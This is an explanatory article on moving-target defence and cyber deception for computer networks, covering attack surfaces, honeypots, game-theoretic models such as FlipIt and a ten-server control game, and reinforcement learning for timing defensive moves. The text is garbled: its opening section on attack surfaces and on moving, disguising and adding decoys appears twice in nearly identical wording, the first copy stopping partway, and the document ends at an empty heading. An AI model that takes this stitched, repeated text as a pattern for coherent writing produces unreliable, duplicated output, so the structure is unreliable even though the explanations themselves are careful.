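# Games of attack and defence on changing computer networks: deep reinforcement learning and differential privacy

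## What is an attack surface, and what does it mean to move or disguise it?

Moving-target defence and cyber deception protect a computer network by making an attacker's knowledge of it unreliable. In moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing the network so that the attacker's information goes out of date. In cyber deception, the defender feeds the attacker false information. Firewalls, passwords and software updates, by contrast, are meant to keep attackers out however much they know. Researchers study the contest between attacker and defender with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Some compute strategies with deep reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning by trial and error. Others choose the false information with differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record.

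A small office, for example, might have a web server that faces the internet and hosts the firm's site. Behind it are an application server that handles orders, a database server that holds the customer records, and an employee's desktop computer. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tests defences on a network with nearly the same layout. The attacker there, like the office's, wants the contents of the database and has to go through the web server and then the application server to reach them.

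An attack usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information to use later. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, distinguishes active scanning, in which the attacker sends traffic to the target's own machines, from research that never touches them, such as looking up who owns an internet address. In a typical scan of the office's web server, the attacker's software tries the numbered ports on which services wait for connections and notes which ones answer. It also reads the banner, a line of text in which many services give their name and version. According to MITRE's *Active Scanning*, the attacker then checks whether that software and version match a usable exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Ye,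 Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses the word configuration for the attributes the attacker wants to learn, such as a machine's operating system, its file system and the services it hosts.

NIST's *attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the office, these points include the web server's open ports, the site's login form and the employee's email. The attack surface also depends on where the attacker is. The application server may be out of reach from the internet, but its ports become part of the surface for an attacker who has captured the web server.

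In most networks, addresses, routes and services change very little from week to week. Farhad and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore use what it learned at one stage of a break-in during later stages.

### Moving, disguising and adding decoys

One remedy is to change the real system, which is called moving-target defence. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, trace the idea back to work on fault-tolerant computing in the 1970s; the name took hold after a US government research programme promoted the idea in 2009. They compare it to the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the pea after the operator has moved the cups. In the office, the defender might give the application server a new address every few minutes or rebuild it on a different operating system. This makes accurate information that the attacker has already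 collected out of date. If a scan on Monday found Linux at a certain address and the defender has since changed both the address and the operating system, a Linux exploit sent to the old address on Tuesday does nothing.

How much a move disrupts the network depends on what moves. Rebuilding a machine takes it out of service for a while. Changing its address is much less disruptive but still adds work. Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla (2026), in *Resource versus Responsiveness*, measured the effect on a test network of 500 machines that all received new addresses every 60 seconds. A central program, the controller, has to pass each change on to the network's switches while it also sets up new connections. Two of the three controllers they tested did both at once, and messages on new connections made the round trip in about 0.13 and 0.16 milliseconds. The third, Ryu, handles one job at a time. Its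 round trips averaged about 16 milliseconds and a small fraction of new connections failed, but it needed only about a tenth of the memory. All three kept existing connections alive. The periodic part of the controller's work grows in proportion to how often addresses change, so changing them twice as often doubles it.

The defender can also leave the machine unchanged and falsify what a scan of it shows, which is called obfuscation. Shi, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem*, give the example of a machine that runs Red Hat Linux with ports 22 and 1433 open but appears in a scan as a Windows machine with ports 22 and 445 open. The attacker's information is therefore wrong from the start, whereas moving would make it out of date later. Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, illustrate the benefit with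 a network of three web servers, one running NGINX and two running Tomcat, and an attacker with an exploit only for NGINX. If the scans are accurate, the attacker strikes the right machine at once, but if they are falsified, the attacker may have to try all three, which takes time and gives the defender more chances to notice.

Obfuscation doesn't require rebuilding anything, but it has drawbacks. Disguising how quickly a machine replies means delaying its packets for legitimate users as well as attackers. Some disguises are implausible, such as Shi and colleagues' example of a Linux machine that seems to offer ActiveX, a Windows technology. Obfuscation also leaves the flaw in place. In the model of Ye and colleagues, an attacker who breaks into a disguised machine gains the real machine's value, whatever it looked like. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021) add in *Game-Theoretic and Machine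 Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* that an attacker can check most false information about a system by trying it out, so the deception does not work for long.

A honeypot is a decoy machine with no productive use, there only to attract attackers. The office might add a second "database server" full of invented customers. The attacker's list of targets then includes worthless entries, and an attacker who connects to the decoy reveals its presence. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that deployed such decoys, sorts them by how much they imitate. Low-interaction honeypots offer only the basics of a service, medium-interaction ones offer part of its functions, and high-interaction ones offer a full system.

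## What is an attack surface, and what does it mean to move or disguise it?

Moving-target defence and cyber deception protect a computer network by making an attacker's knowledge of it unreliable. In moving-target defence, the defender keeps changing the network so that the attacker's information goes out of date. In cyber deception, the defender gives the attacker false information. Firewalls, passwords and software updates are instead meant to keep an attacker out however much it knows. Researchers study the contest between attacker and defender with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides. Some compute strategies with deep reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning by trial and error. Others choose the false information with differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record.

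Our example is a small office whose web server faces the internet and shows the firm's site. Behind it, an application server handles orders, a database server holds the customer records, and an employee works at a desktop computer. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tests defences on a network with nearly the same layout. The attacker there, like the office's, wants the contents of the database, and has to go through the web server and then the application server to reach them.

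An attack usually begins with reconnaissance, the gathering of information for later use. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, distinguishes active scanning, in which the attacker sends traffic to the target's machines, from research that never touches them, such as looking up who owns an internet address. To scan the office's web server, the attacker's software typically tries the numbered ports on which services wait for connections and notes which ones answer. It then reads the banner, a line of text in which many services give their name and version. According to MITRE's *Active Scanning*, the attacker next checks whether that software and version match an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020)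 uses the word "configuration" for the set of attributes the attacker is after, such as a machine's operating system, its file system and the services it hosts.

The glossary entry *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the office, these points include the web server's open ports, the site's login form and the employee's email. The attack surface depends on the attacker's position. The application server may be out of reach from the internet, but its ports become part of the surface once the attacker has captured the web server.

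In most networks, addresses, routes and services change very little from week to week, so an attacker can use what it learns early in a break-in at later stages, as Farhad and colleagues point out.

### Moving, disguising and adding decoys

One remedy is to change the attack surface itself, which is called moving-target defence. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back to work on fault-tolerant computing in the 1970s. Research on it grew quickly after a US government programme promoted it in 2009. The paper compares moving-target defence to the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides the pea after the operator has moved the cups. In the office, the defender might give the application server a new address every few minutes or rebuild it on a different operating system. Information that was correct when the attacker collected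 it then goes out of date. If a scan on Monday found Linux at a certain address and the defender has since changed both the operating system and the address, a Linux exploit sent to the old address on Tuesday does nothing.

Some moves disrupt a network more than others. Rebuilding a machine takes it out of service for a while. Changing its address is much less disruptive but still has some overhead, which *Resource versus Responsiveness* (Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla, 2026) measured on a test network of 500 machines that all received new addresses every 60 seconds. A central program, the controller, has to pass each change on to the network's switches while also setting up new connections. Two of the three controllers tested did both at once, and the round trip for new traffic took about 0.13 and 0.16 milliseconds. The third, Ryu, handles one job at a time. Its round trips averaged about 16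 milliseconds and a small fraction of new connections failed, but it needed only about a tenth of the memory. All three kept existing connections alive. The periodic part of the controller's work is proportional to how often addresses change, so changing them twice as often doubles it.

The defender can also use obfuscation, which leaves the machine unchanged but falsifies what a scan of it shows, so the attacker's information is wrong from the start. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (Shi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a machine that runs Red Hat Linux with ports 22 and 1433 open but looks, in a scan, like a Windows machine with ports 22 and 445 open. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with one web server running the program NGINX and two running Tomcat, and an attacker with an exploit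 for NGINX only. With accurate scans, the attacker strikes the NGINX server at once, but false scans may force it to try all three, which takes time and gives the defender more chances to notice.

Obfuscation avoids rebuilding anything, but it has drawbacks. Disguising how quickly a machine replies means delaying its packets. Some disguises are implausible. Shi and colleagues give the example of a Linux machine that seems to offer ActiveX, a Windows technology. Obfuscation also leaves the underlying flaw in place. In the model of Ye and colleagues, an attacker who breaks into a disguised machine gains what the real machine is worth, whatever it looked like. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, add that an attacker can check most false information about a system by trying it out, so it does not fool anyone for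 long.

A honeypot is a decoy machine that exists only to attract attackers. The office might add a second "database server" full of invented customers. Some entries on the attacker's list of targets are then worthless, and an attacker who connects to the decoy reveals itself. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of decoys for AI servers, sorts honeypots by how much they imitate: low-interaction ones offer the skeleton of a service, medium-interaction ones some of its functions, and high-interaction ones a full system. Less complete imitations are easier to spot. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites Vetterl and Clayton, who could recognise low- and medium-interaction honeypots from small differences in how they implement network protocols. Ye and colleagues assume that an attacker who hits a honeypot loses as much as it would have gained from the real machine. That assumption seems to favour the defender,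 because an attacker who recognises the decoy early loses only a few minutes.

Researchers disagree on where these ideas end. Cho and colleagues distinguish moving from deceiving because moving involves no lie, but they report that earlier surveys treated deception as a kind of moving-target defence, while deception researchers treated moving-target defence as a kind of deception. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, use "obfuscation" to mean hiding valuable information in added noise, which is not the sense used here. Address changes are a borderline case. In the system that Chakkour and colleagues tested, each machine keeps a permanent address, and the others reach it through a temporary one. Lu, Wang and Zhao (2020), in *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security*, class such address hopping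 as deception, but it fits better under moving because the temporary address does lead to the machine until it expires.

### What to change, how and when

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes any moving-target defence by three choices: which configurations the system can switch between, how it picks the next one, and when it switches.

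A defender can change an address, a port, an operating system or a piece of software. The set of possible values has to be large, or the attacker can guess. Chakkour and colleagues drew temporary addresses for 500 machines from a pool of 6,000, so a random guess would find a machine about once in twelve tries. A pool of that size is enough to make an old list of addresses useless, but it would hardly slow an attacker who can scan thousands of addresses a minute.

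Cho and colleagues divide the ways of changing an attack surface into shuffling (rearranging existing elements, such as which machine has which address), diversity (swapping in different software that does the same job) and redundancy (keeping several copies of a service). Shuffling without diversity achieves little against some attacks. For example, if the office switches its website between two identical Linux installations, the same exploit works on both.

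The defender can move the attack surface at fixed or random intervals, or in response to an event such as an intrusion alert. A long interval gives the attacker time to scan and then break in, while a short one wastes resources on moves when nobody is attacking. Moving only after an alert avoids this waste but depends on detecting the attacker. Some designs therefore move after each alert and also when a maximum time has passed without one.

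### Why the defender has to randomise

Suppose the office switches its web server between Linux and Windows every night. An attacker who watches for a week knows which system will run the next day and prepares an exploit for it. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the next configuration must be chosen with some randomness, because an attacker with enough time will learn any deterministic rule.

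A fixed disguise has a similar weakness. If the database server always looks like a Windows file server and nothing else does, an attacker who finds this out can identify the database as surely by its false label as by its true one. A disguise that makes several machines look alike works better. In an example from Schlenker and colleagues, a server worth 10 to the attacker and a server worth nothing look the same, so even an attacker who knows the scheme can expect to gain only 5 from attacking one of them. After breaking in, however, the attacker learns which server it reached. The attacker in the model of Ye and colleagues keeps count of such discoveries and uses them to guess better in later rounds.

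The value of a move or a disguise depends on what the attacker expects, which should in turn depend on how the defender chooses. Game theory deals with choices that depend on each other in this way. It describes a contest by its players (here the attacker and the defender), the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does for every combination of actions.

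In an example with invented numbers, the defender runs the office's web server on either Linux or Windows each morning. The attacker, who cannot see which, prepares one exploit for the day. A break-in is worth 6 to the attacker on the Linux version, because that version stores a password for the application server, and 3 on the Windows version. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Attacker's gain | Linux exploit | Windows exploit |
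|---|---|---|
| Server runs Linux | 6 | 0 |
| Server runs Windows | 0 | 3 |

A best response is a strategy that gains a player the most against a fixed strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response to a defender who always runs Linux is the Linux exploit, which gains 6 a day. The best response to one who always runs Windows is the Windows exploit, which gains 3. A defender who alternates on a schedule the attacker has learned loses 4.5 a day on average, which is worse than always running Windows. If the defender chooses by tossing a fair coin instead, the average loss falls back to 3, because the attacker can prepare the Linux exploit every time and succeed half the time.

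The defender does best by running Linux with probability 1/3. The Linux exploit then earns the attacker 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average and the Windows exploit 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. By the same arithmetic, the attacker does best by preparing the Linux exploit with probability 1/3. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both strategies are mixed, meaning that each player draws its choice from a probability distribution.

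The best defence depends on what the attacker can see. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Pawlick and colleagues note that security models often have the defender commit first, assuming that the attacker will observe the defence and react. If the attacker in the office example learns the probabilities but not which system is running that day, the defender still loses only 2. If the attacker can see which system is running before choosing an exploit, randomising is useless, and the defender should stay on Windows and accept a loss of 3. In the model by Schlenker and colleagues, the defender commits without randomising, because administrators change their networks so rarely that the attacker's view hardly changes.

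The table also leaves out the cost of switching, a limitation of mixed strategies that Pawlick and colleagues describe, drawing on work by Rass and others. If the office made a fresh draw every morning, it would change systems on four days out of nine. If each change costs more than 2.25, the defender would do better to leave the server on Windows. A model has to run over many steps to count such costs properly, with today's choice affecting tomorrow's position.

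Over many steps the players also learn things, but seldom everything, which is called partial observation. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, give the examples of an attacker who cannot tell a real service from a honeypot and a defender who cannot tell an attack from ordinary congestion. In the server-control game in the next section, both sides also act on incomplete information about who controls which server. Each player therefore needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far, and a mixed strategy becomes a probability distribution over policies. A defender who chooses between two systems each day for ten days, and each evening either receives an alert or does not, has more than 10³⁰⁷ possible policies, so nobody can write out the game's payoff table and solve it.

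Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy without listing every possible one. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy towards actions that have led to more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or estimates the value of each action, so what the program learns in one situation carries over to similar ones.

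## How is the contest written down as a game that runs over time?

Before a program can learn a policy by trial and error, someone has to define the game: what can happen to the network, what each player can do and see at each step, and what each player wants. Many models build on *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game about attackers who take over a system without anyone noticing.

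### FlipIt: two players and one resource

In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for a single resource, such as a server, a password or a cryptographic key. Each has a button that puts the player in control but incurs a fixed penalty when pressed. Neither player sees the other press, so a player learns who held the resource only when it presses its own button. If it already held the resource, the press was wasted. A player's score is the fraction of time it is in control minus its total penalties per unit of time.

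Suppose each press deducts one hour of control from the defender's score or 1.5 hours from the attacker's, and both press at regular intervals from a random starting time. In the equilibrium that van Dijk and colleagues derive, the defender presses every 3 hours and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker controls the resource a third of the time, but the deductions for its presses cancel this out, so its average score per hour is zero. The defender controls the resource two-thirds of the time and averages 1/3 per hour after deductions.

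The defender can do better by pressing slightly more often than every 3 hours. An attacker who presses once in each gap can then expect to hold the resource for less than 1.5 hours, which doesn't cover the cost of pressing. The attacker's best response is to give up, which doubles the defender's score to about 2/3. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker has given up, the defender would gain by pressing less often, and attacking would then be worthwhile again. The fast schedule deters only an attacker who expects the defender to stick to it, so the argument needs a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to its schedule.

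Pressing at regular intervals also fails against an attacker that learns, each time it presses, when the defender last pressed. The attacker can work out the schedule, press just after the defender every time and stay in control almost permanently. The defender can instead wait a random time between presses, drawn from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last press doesn't help predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's extra information is then useless and that it does best to press at regular intervals. In *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019), a reinforcement learner that used this kind of feedback converged on the best adaptive strategy against both regular and exponential schedules.

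FlipIt leaves out much of what matters in moving-target defence. Every press succeeds, so the attacker can't learn from failed attempts and the defender can't make the attacker's knowledge out of date. A player controls the resource completely or not at all, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025), an extension that adds insiders, keeps this rule. Pressing lowers the defender's score but never takes the server offline. Both players also see equally little, which is often unrealistic. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that an attacker with a stolen password can check whether it still works by trying to log in, whereas a defender who resets the password doesn't find out whether anybody had stolen it. *PoolFlip* (2025) extends FlipIt to train defenders against many kinds of attacker.

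### The server-control game

Prakash and Wellman (2015) turned FlipIt into a game over several servers, in which an attack may need many attempts and the defender's countermeasure interrupts the service. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2020) uses a slightly modified version as the setting for deep reinforcement learning. The game has ten servers, all under the defender's control at the start, and lasts 1,000 steps. At each step the attacker may probe at most one server and the defender may reimage at most one, whereas Prakash and Wellman let each player act on any number of servers at once.

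The state of each server consists of three facts: how many times the attacker has probed it since the last reimage, who controls it, and whether it is online, or if not, when the defender reimaged it. The servers are independent, so capturing one doesn't make it easier to capture another. This is a large simplification, because in the office from the previous section, a defender who keeps control of the web server protects everything behind it.

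A probe captures the server with probability

1 − exp(−α(ρ + 1)),

where ρ is the number of earlier probes since the last reimage and α determines how much the attacker learns from each one. Eghtesad and colleagues set α to 0.05. The first probe then succeeds about 5% of the time, and each failure makes the next attempt more promising.

| Probe since the last reimage | Chance that this probe succeeds | Chance of compromise by then |
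|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2nd | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 5th | 22.1% | 52.8% |
| 10th | 39.3% | 93.6% |

The last column is calculated by multiplying the chances that each probe fails. The server survives n probes with probability exp(−α) × exp(−2α) × … × exp(−nα), which equals exp(−αn(n + 1)/2). On average the attacker needs between five and six probes. If it learned nothing from its failures and every probe had the same 4.9% chance, it would need about 20, and ten probes would capture the server only 39% of the time. The difference shows how much the attacker gains from its accumulated knowledge, which a moving-target defence tries to destroy.

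A reimage takes the server offline for seven steps, after which it returns under the defender's control with ρ reset to zero. A defender who reimaged at every step would keep seven of the ten servers offline at any time, so the defender has to choose when to reimage.

The complete reset is a strong assumption. If the office rebuilt its web server from the same disk image, the attacker would lose control but would still know which flaw to use, so its next attempt would be far more likely to succeed than its first. The reimage in this game therefore has to represent a rebuild that also changes the configuration enough that nothing the attacker learned remains useful.

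### What each player sees

The defender always knows which servers are online. It notices each probe with a fixed probability, which Eghtesad and colleagues set to 1 in their baseline, but it never sees whether a probe succeeded.

The attacker always knows which servers it controls, and it notices at once when the defender reimages one of them. If the defender reimages a server the attacker doesn't control, the attacker finds out only by probing the server while it is offline. The attacker's count of its progress can therefore be wrong. After ten failed probes of a server, the attacker expects the next one to have a 42% chance of success, but if the defender has reimaged the server since then, the true chance is back to 5%.

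The contest is a partially observable stochastic game because the state changes with both players' actions and neither player sees all of it. It is not a Stackelberg game, since neither sees the other's choice before acting.

The defender's observations are harder to interpret than the attacker's. If the defender has seen only a few probes on a server, the server may be safe because the attacker has hardly tried it, or the attacker may have gained control early by luck and stopped probing.

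Suppose that an attacker probes one server at every step, picked at random from those it doesn't control. The defender has seen three probes on one server, and the attacker so far controls no others. The attacker would not have made the third probe if either of the first two had succeeded, so the chance that the server is compromised right after the third probe is the chance that this probe worked, about 14%. Then 20 steps pass without another probe on that server. An attacker that had not captured it would leave it alone for that long only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the server is compromised has risen to about 57%. The chance is higher if the attacker has captured other servers in the meantime, because it then had fewer left to choose from.

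So a long silence can be a worse sign for the defender than another probe, but that depends on how the attacker behaves. The same observations would call for a different estimate if the attacker works on one server at a time and has moved on to the next, or pauses to avoid attention. The defender needs some idea of the attacker's policy to interpret its log, and the attacker can choose a policy that exploits how the defender interprets it.

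One of Prakash and Wellman's hand-written rules for the defender reimages both servers that have received many probes and servers on which the defender has seen no probes for a while. Eghtesad and colleagues wanted the defender to learn its own rule, but a policy that takes in the whole history of the game would be too large to compute. They instead gave the defender's policy two additional numbers for each server, the time since the last observed probe and the time since the last reimage. The attacker's policy also receives the time since its last probe of each server, because the defender is more likely to have reset the attacker's progress on a server that the attacker has not probed for a long time.

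### What each player wants

A player's payoff at each step depends on how many servers it controls and how many are offline:

payoff = w × f(share controlled) + (1 − w) × f(share controlled or offline).

The weight w determines whether offline servers count toward a player's payoff. If w is 1, a player benefits only from servers that are online and under its control. If w is 0, an offline server is worth as much to the player as one it controls. Each probe also lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.20. The defender has no explicit deduction for reimaging a server but may lose payoff while the server is offline.

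The function f is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − 0.2))).

The 5 is the slope, and the 0.2 is the threshold, the share of servers at which the curve passes 1/2 and is steepest. Eghtesad and colleagues print this formula without the "1 +" in the denominator. Taken literally, their version is an exponential that reaches 54.6 when a player controls every server, and would produce total payoffs in the thousands.

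Eghtesad and colleagues' results show that they used the logistic curve. They discount payoffs by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a constant payoff adds up to almost exactly 100 times its value over a game of 1,000 steps. If neither player ever acts, the defender controls all ten servers and receives f(1) = 0.9820 per step, for a total of 98.20. The attacker controls none and receives f(0) = 0.2689 per step, for a total of 26.89. Both totals match the reported ones. With the threshold raised to 0.8, the corrected formula gives 73.10 and 1.80, which also match a pair of reported payoffs, apparently for a game in which attacking isn't worthwhile.

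An attacker who holds nothing and does nothing therefore scores 26.89 in the baseline game. This score has no security meaning and arises only because the logistic curve is well above zero when the attacker's share of servers is zero. An attacker's score has to be compared with 26.89 rather than with 0, so a score of 46 means that attacking added about 19.

The curve also makes the first few servers far more valuable to the attacker than to the defender. If the attacker captures two of the ten, its payoff per step rises from 0.27 to 0.50, while the defender's falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. The attacker gains about eight times what the defender loses, so the game isn't zero-sum, unlike the one in the previous section's table of Linux and Windows exploits, where one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Probes are another reason it isn't zero-sum, because each one lowers the attacker's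 payoff by 0.20 without raising the defender's.

The weights allow four combinations of goals. An attacker who wants control needs servers that are online and under its control, while one who wants disruption also benefits from servers that are offline. A defender who cares about availability needs its servers online, while one who cares about confidentiality only needs to stop the attacker from controlling them. The table gives the payoffs per step, before any deduction for probes, when the defender controls six servers, the attacker controls two and two are offline.

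| Attacker wants | Defender wants | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Availability | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Control | Confidentiality | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Disruption | Availability | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Disruption | Confidentiality | 0.73 | 0.95 |

A defender who cares only about confidentiality has an easy game, because it can keep most of the network offline by reimaging servers without lowering its payoff. Few real organisations could accept that much downtime. If the attacker facing this defender wants disruption, both players benefit from every offline server, so their interests partly coincide.

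Eghtesad and colleagues focus on an attacker who wants disruption and a defender who wants availability. Here, every reimage of a healthy server helps the attacker. Suppose the defender controls all ten servers and reimages one because of a false alarm. Over the seven steps that the server is offline, the defender loses about 0.08 in total and the attacker gains about 0.76, nearly enough to offset the penalty for four probes. In their simulations of simple fixed strategies, an attacker who never acts scores 46.03 instead of 26.89 when the defender reimages a random server every four steps. The defender's score drops only from 98.20 to 95.83.

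A program trained to maximise the defender's payoff won't learn to account for how false alarms help the attacker, because the attacker's gain isn't part of that payoff. The office would need a different payoff function if it considered an hour of downtime as serious as an hour of intrusion, or if it wanted to make attacks unprofitable in general. The slope and threshold also determine how much a partial compromise lowers the payoff. Losing two servers out of ten barely lowers it here, which would make little sense if one of them held the customer records.

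The discount factor also affects behaviour, because both actions have immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits. The attacker may need many probes before it captures anything, and the defender has to do without a server for seven steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its value, and Eghtesad and colleagues note that a player's best policy may then be never to act. They chose 0.99, which raises that share to 82% but makes learning harder.

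### When to move

In the server-control game, each player decides at every step whether to act and on which server, so a single policy covers both timing and target. Other models treat timing as a separate decision, usually because moves use a lot of resources or the defender can make only a few.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach* (Sun, Fei and colleagues, 2025) combines FlipIt with a Stackelberg game. The defender and attacker compete for control of the attack surface. In each stage, the defender first either moves the attack surface or waits, and the attacker then chooses how intensively to attack.

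The state of the network depends on whether three measurements exceed their thresholds: the attack frequency, the system load, and how long the attack surface has been exposed. The network is normal if all three are below their thresholds, fragile if only the attack frequency is above, damaged if all three are above, and recovering if only the load is above. The attacker counts as controlling the attack surface while the network is damaged. These definitions cover four of the eight possible combinations. They leave out the case of a patient attacker who sends little traffic but has known a machine's address for a long time, although FlipIt was meant for such stealthy attackers.

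The defender knows the thresholds, but the attacker has to discover them by trial and error. The attacker estimates the thresholds, and the defender estimates what the attacker currently believes they are. Sun and colleagues call each estimate a belief factor. The defender decides when to move based on the distance between the true thresholds and its estimate of the attacker's beliefs, aiming to move before the attacker has learned the thresholds. The payoff combines security, performance and cost with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, plus a term for errors in the beliefs. The defender's security is the fraction of time it controls the attack surface, much as in FlipIt.

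Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 400 machines with changing addresses, against 50 to 200 scanning machines. Every machine the scanners found became a scanner too. Without address changes, the scanners found nearly all the machines within 100 to 300 seconds. With the learned timing, more than half remained undiscovered. The method also changed addresses less often than three earlier address-hopping methods while keeping the same share of machines undiscovered. The researchers credit the belief factor for part of this, but they compared whole systems that differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed. The test also covers only scanning. An attacker who already has a foothold on a machine may be able to follow it to its new address.

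*When to Deceive* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) studies the timing of deceptions such as false banners and decoy files. It assumes that an attacker who has recognised a trick will not fall for it again, so the defender can use each deception only once and switch only a limited number of times. If the defender switches too early, the attacker has time to recognise the deception before reaching anything important, but if the defender waits too long, the attacker may already have reached it.

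The model has two layers. In the lower one, an attacker moves along a path of five positions, from the web server through three office sites to the critical asset. Both players know where the attacker is, but only the defender knows which deception is active. The attacker starts with a guess about this and updates it by Bayes' rule as it sees how easily it advances. The defender earns payoffs from a deception only while the attacker's belief that it is active stays below a threshold.

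The upper layer decides when to switch deceptions and which one to use next. It works backwards from the last stage, where the defender receives 100 if the attacker is still at the web server and loses 100 if it has reached the asset. At each earlier stage, a program compares the expected value of keeping the current deception with that of switching to each unused one. In simulations that began with no deception and allowed one switch over ten stages, the best plan was to introduce the more sophisticated deception at stage 1 or 2. Switching later at a fixed time did worse, especially with the weaker deception. With two switches, the computed timing did better than switching at equal intervals. Overall, well-timed deceptions made the loss of the asset 25 to 50% less likely than under strategies without switching.

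Those percentages depend on numbers that Yang and Zhu chose. If the attacker's effort suits the active deception and the defender's doesn't, the attacker advances with probability 0.8 when there is no deception, 0.7 with the basic one and 0.6 with the sophisticated one. If the defender's effort suits it too, each probability is 0.5 lower. The sophisticated deception is therefore better at every position by assumption, so it is not surprising that the best plan uses it early. The defender also did worse the longer the attacker could stay in the network, whatever the number of switches, because a longer stay makes the attacker more likely to reach the asset.

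Yang and Zhu's defender can also see how far the attacker has got, an advantage the defender in the server-control game lacks. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) keeps the path through the network but removes this advantage. The attacker is already inside when the game begins, and the defender has to choose which points to protect without knowing the attacker's position. The defender's schedule of activity sets the rounds of the game, so the question of how often to act returns, much as in FlipIt.

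## What is the attacker assumed to know, and what changes when it knows more?

The defender in that last model doesn't know where the attacker is. The attacker's knowledge of the defender matters just as much, and models make widely different assumptions about it. The office's web server is again an example, with a break-in worth 6 on Linux and 3 on Windows.

### From a credulous attacker to one that sees everything

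The weakest attacker believes its scan results. If the office's server runs Windows but is made to look like Linux, this attacker sends a Linux exploit every day and never gets in. Because the attacker's behaviour is fixed and predictable, choosing a disguise is an ordinary optimisation problem, and the defender hardly needs game theory.

A stronger attacker holds beliefs about whether the scan result is true and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the server really runs Linux, and that an exploit for the right system works half the time. The odds that the scan result is true start at 9 to 1, and each failure of the Linux exploit halves them. After four failures they are about 0.56 to 1, and the Linux exploit is still the better choice because a Linux break-in is worth twice as much as a Windows one. After the fifth failure, the attacker switches to the Windows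 exploit. The solution concept for this kind of game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response given its beliefs. The defender may also have beliefs, for example about which type of attacker it faces.

A better-informed attacker knows the defender's randomised plan, from long observation or from an insider, but not today's draw. The office can still limit this attacker to 2 a day by running Linux with probability 1/3. The solution concept for this case is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender commits to the mixed strategy that serves it best once the attacker has responded, and an attacker with several equally good responses picks the one the defender prefers. This assumption about ties is mostly harmless, because the defender can usually shift its probabilities slightly to make that response strictly better for the attacker.

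An attacker that also sees past moves gains nothing extra if each day's draw is independent of the one before, but independent draws require frequent switching. Suppose the office halves its switches by leaving Linux with probability 1/3 and leaving Windows with probability 1/6. It still runs Linux on a third of all days, so an attacker that knows only this share still gains 2. For an attacker that knows what ran yesterday, the Linux exploit is worth 6 × 2/3 = 4 after a Linux day, and the Windows exploit is worth 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 after a Windows day. This attacker gains 3 on average, which is what the office would lose if it always ran Windows, without the added loss from switching. Against this attacker, the defender has to commit to a policy that sets the probabilities for its next move after each possible history, and the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium of the repeated game.

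Some attackers also see part of the defender's random choice for that day. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) gives the examples of an insider and an attacker who notices whether a target is guarded while approaching it. Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) study attackers that change their route through a network in response to the defences they meet, and show that a defence planned without accounting for this can perform arbitrarily worse than one that does account for it.

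### Why so many models let the attacker see the plan

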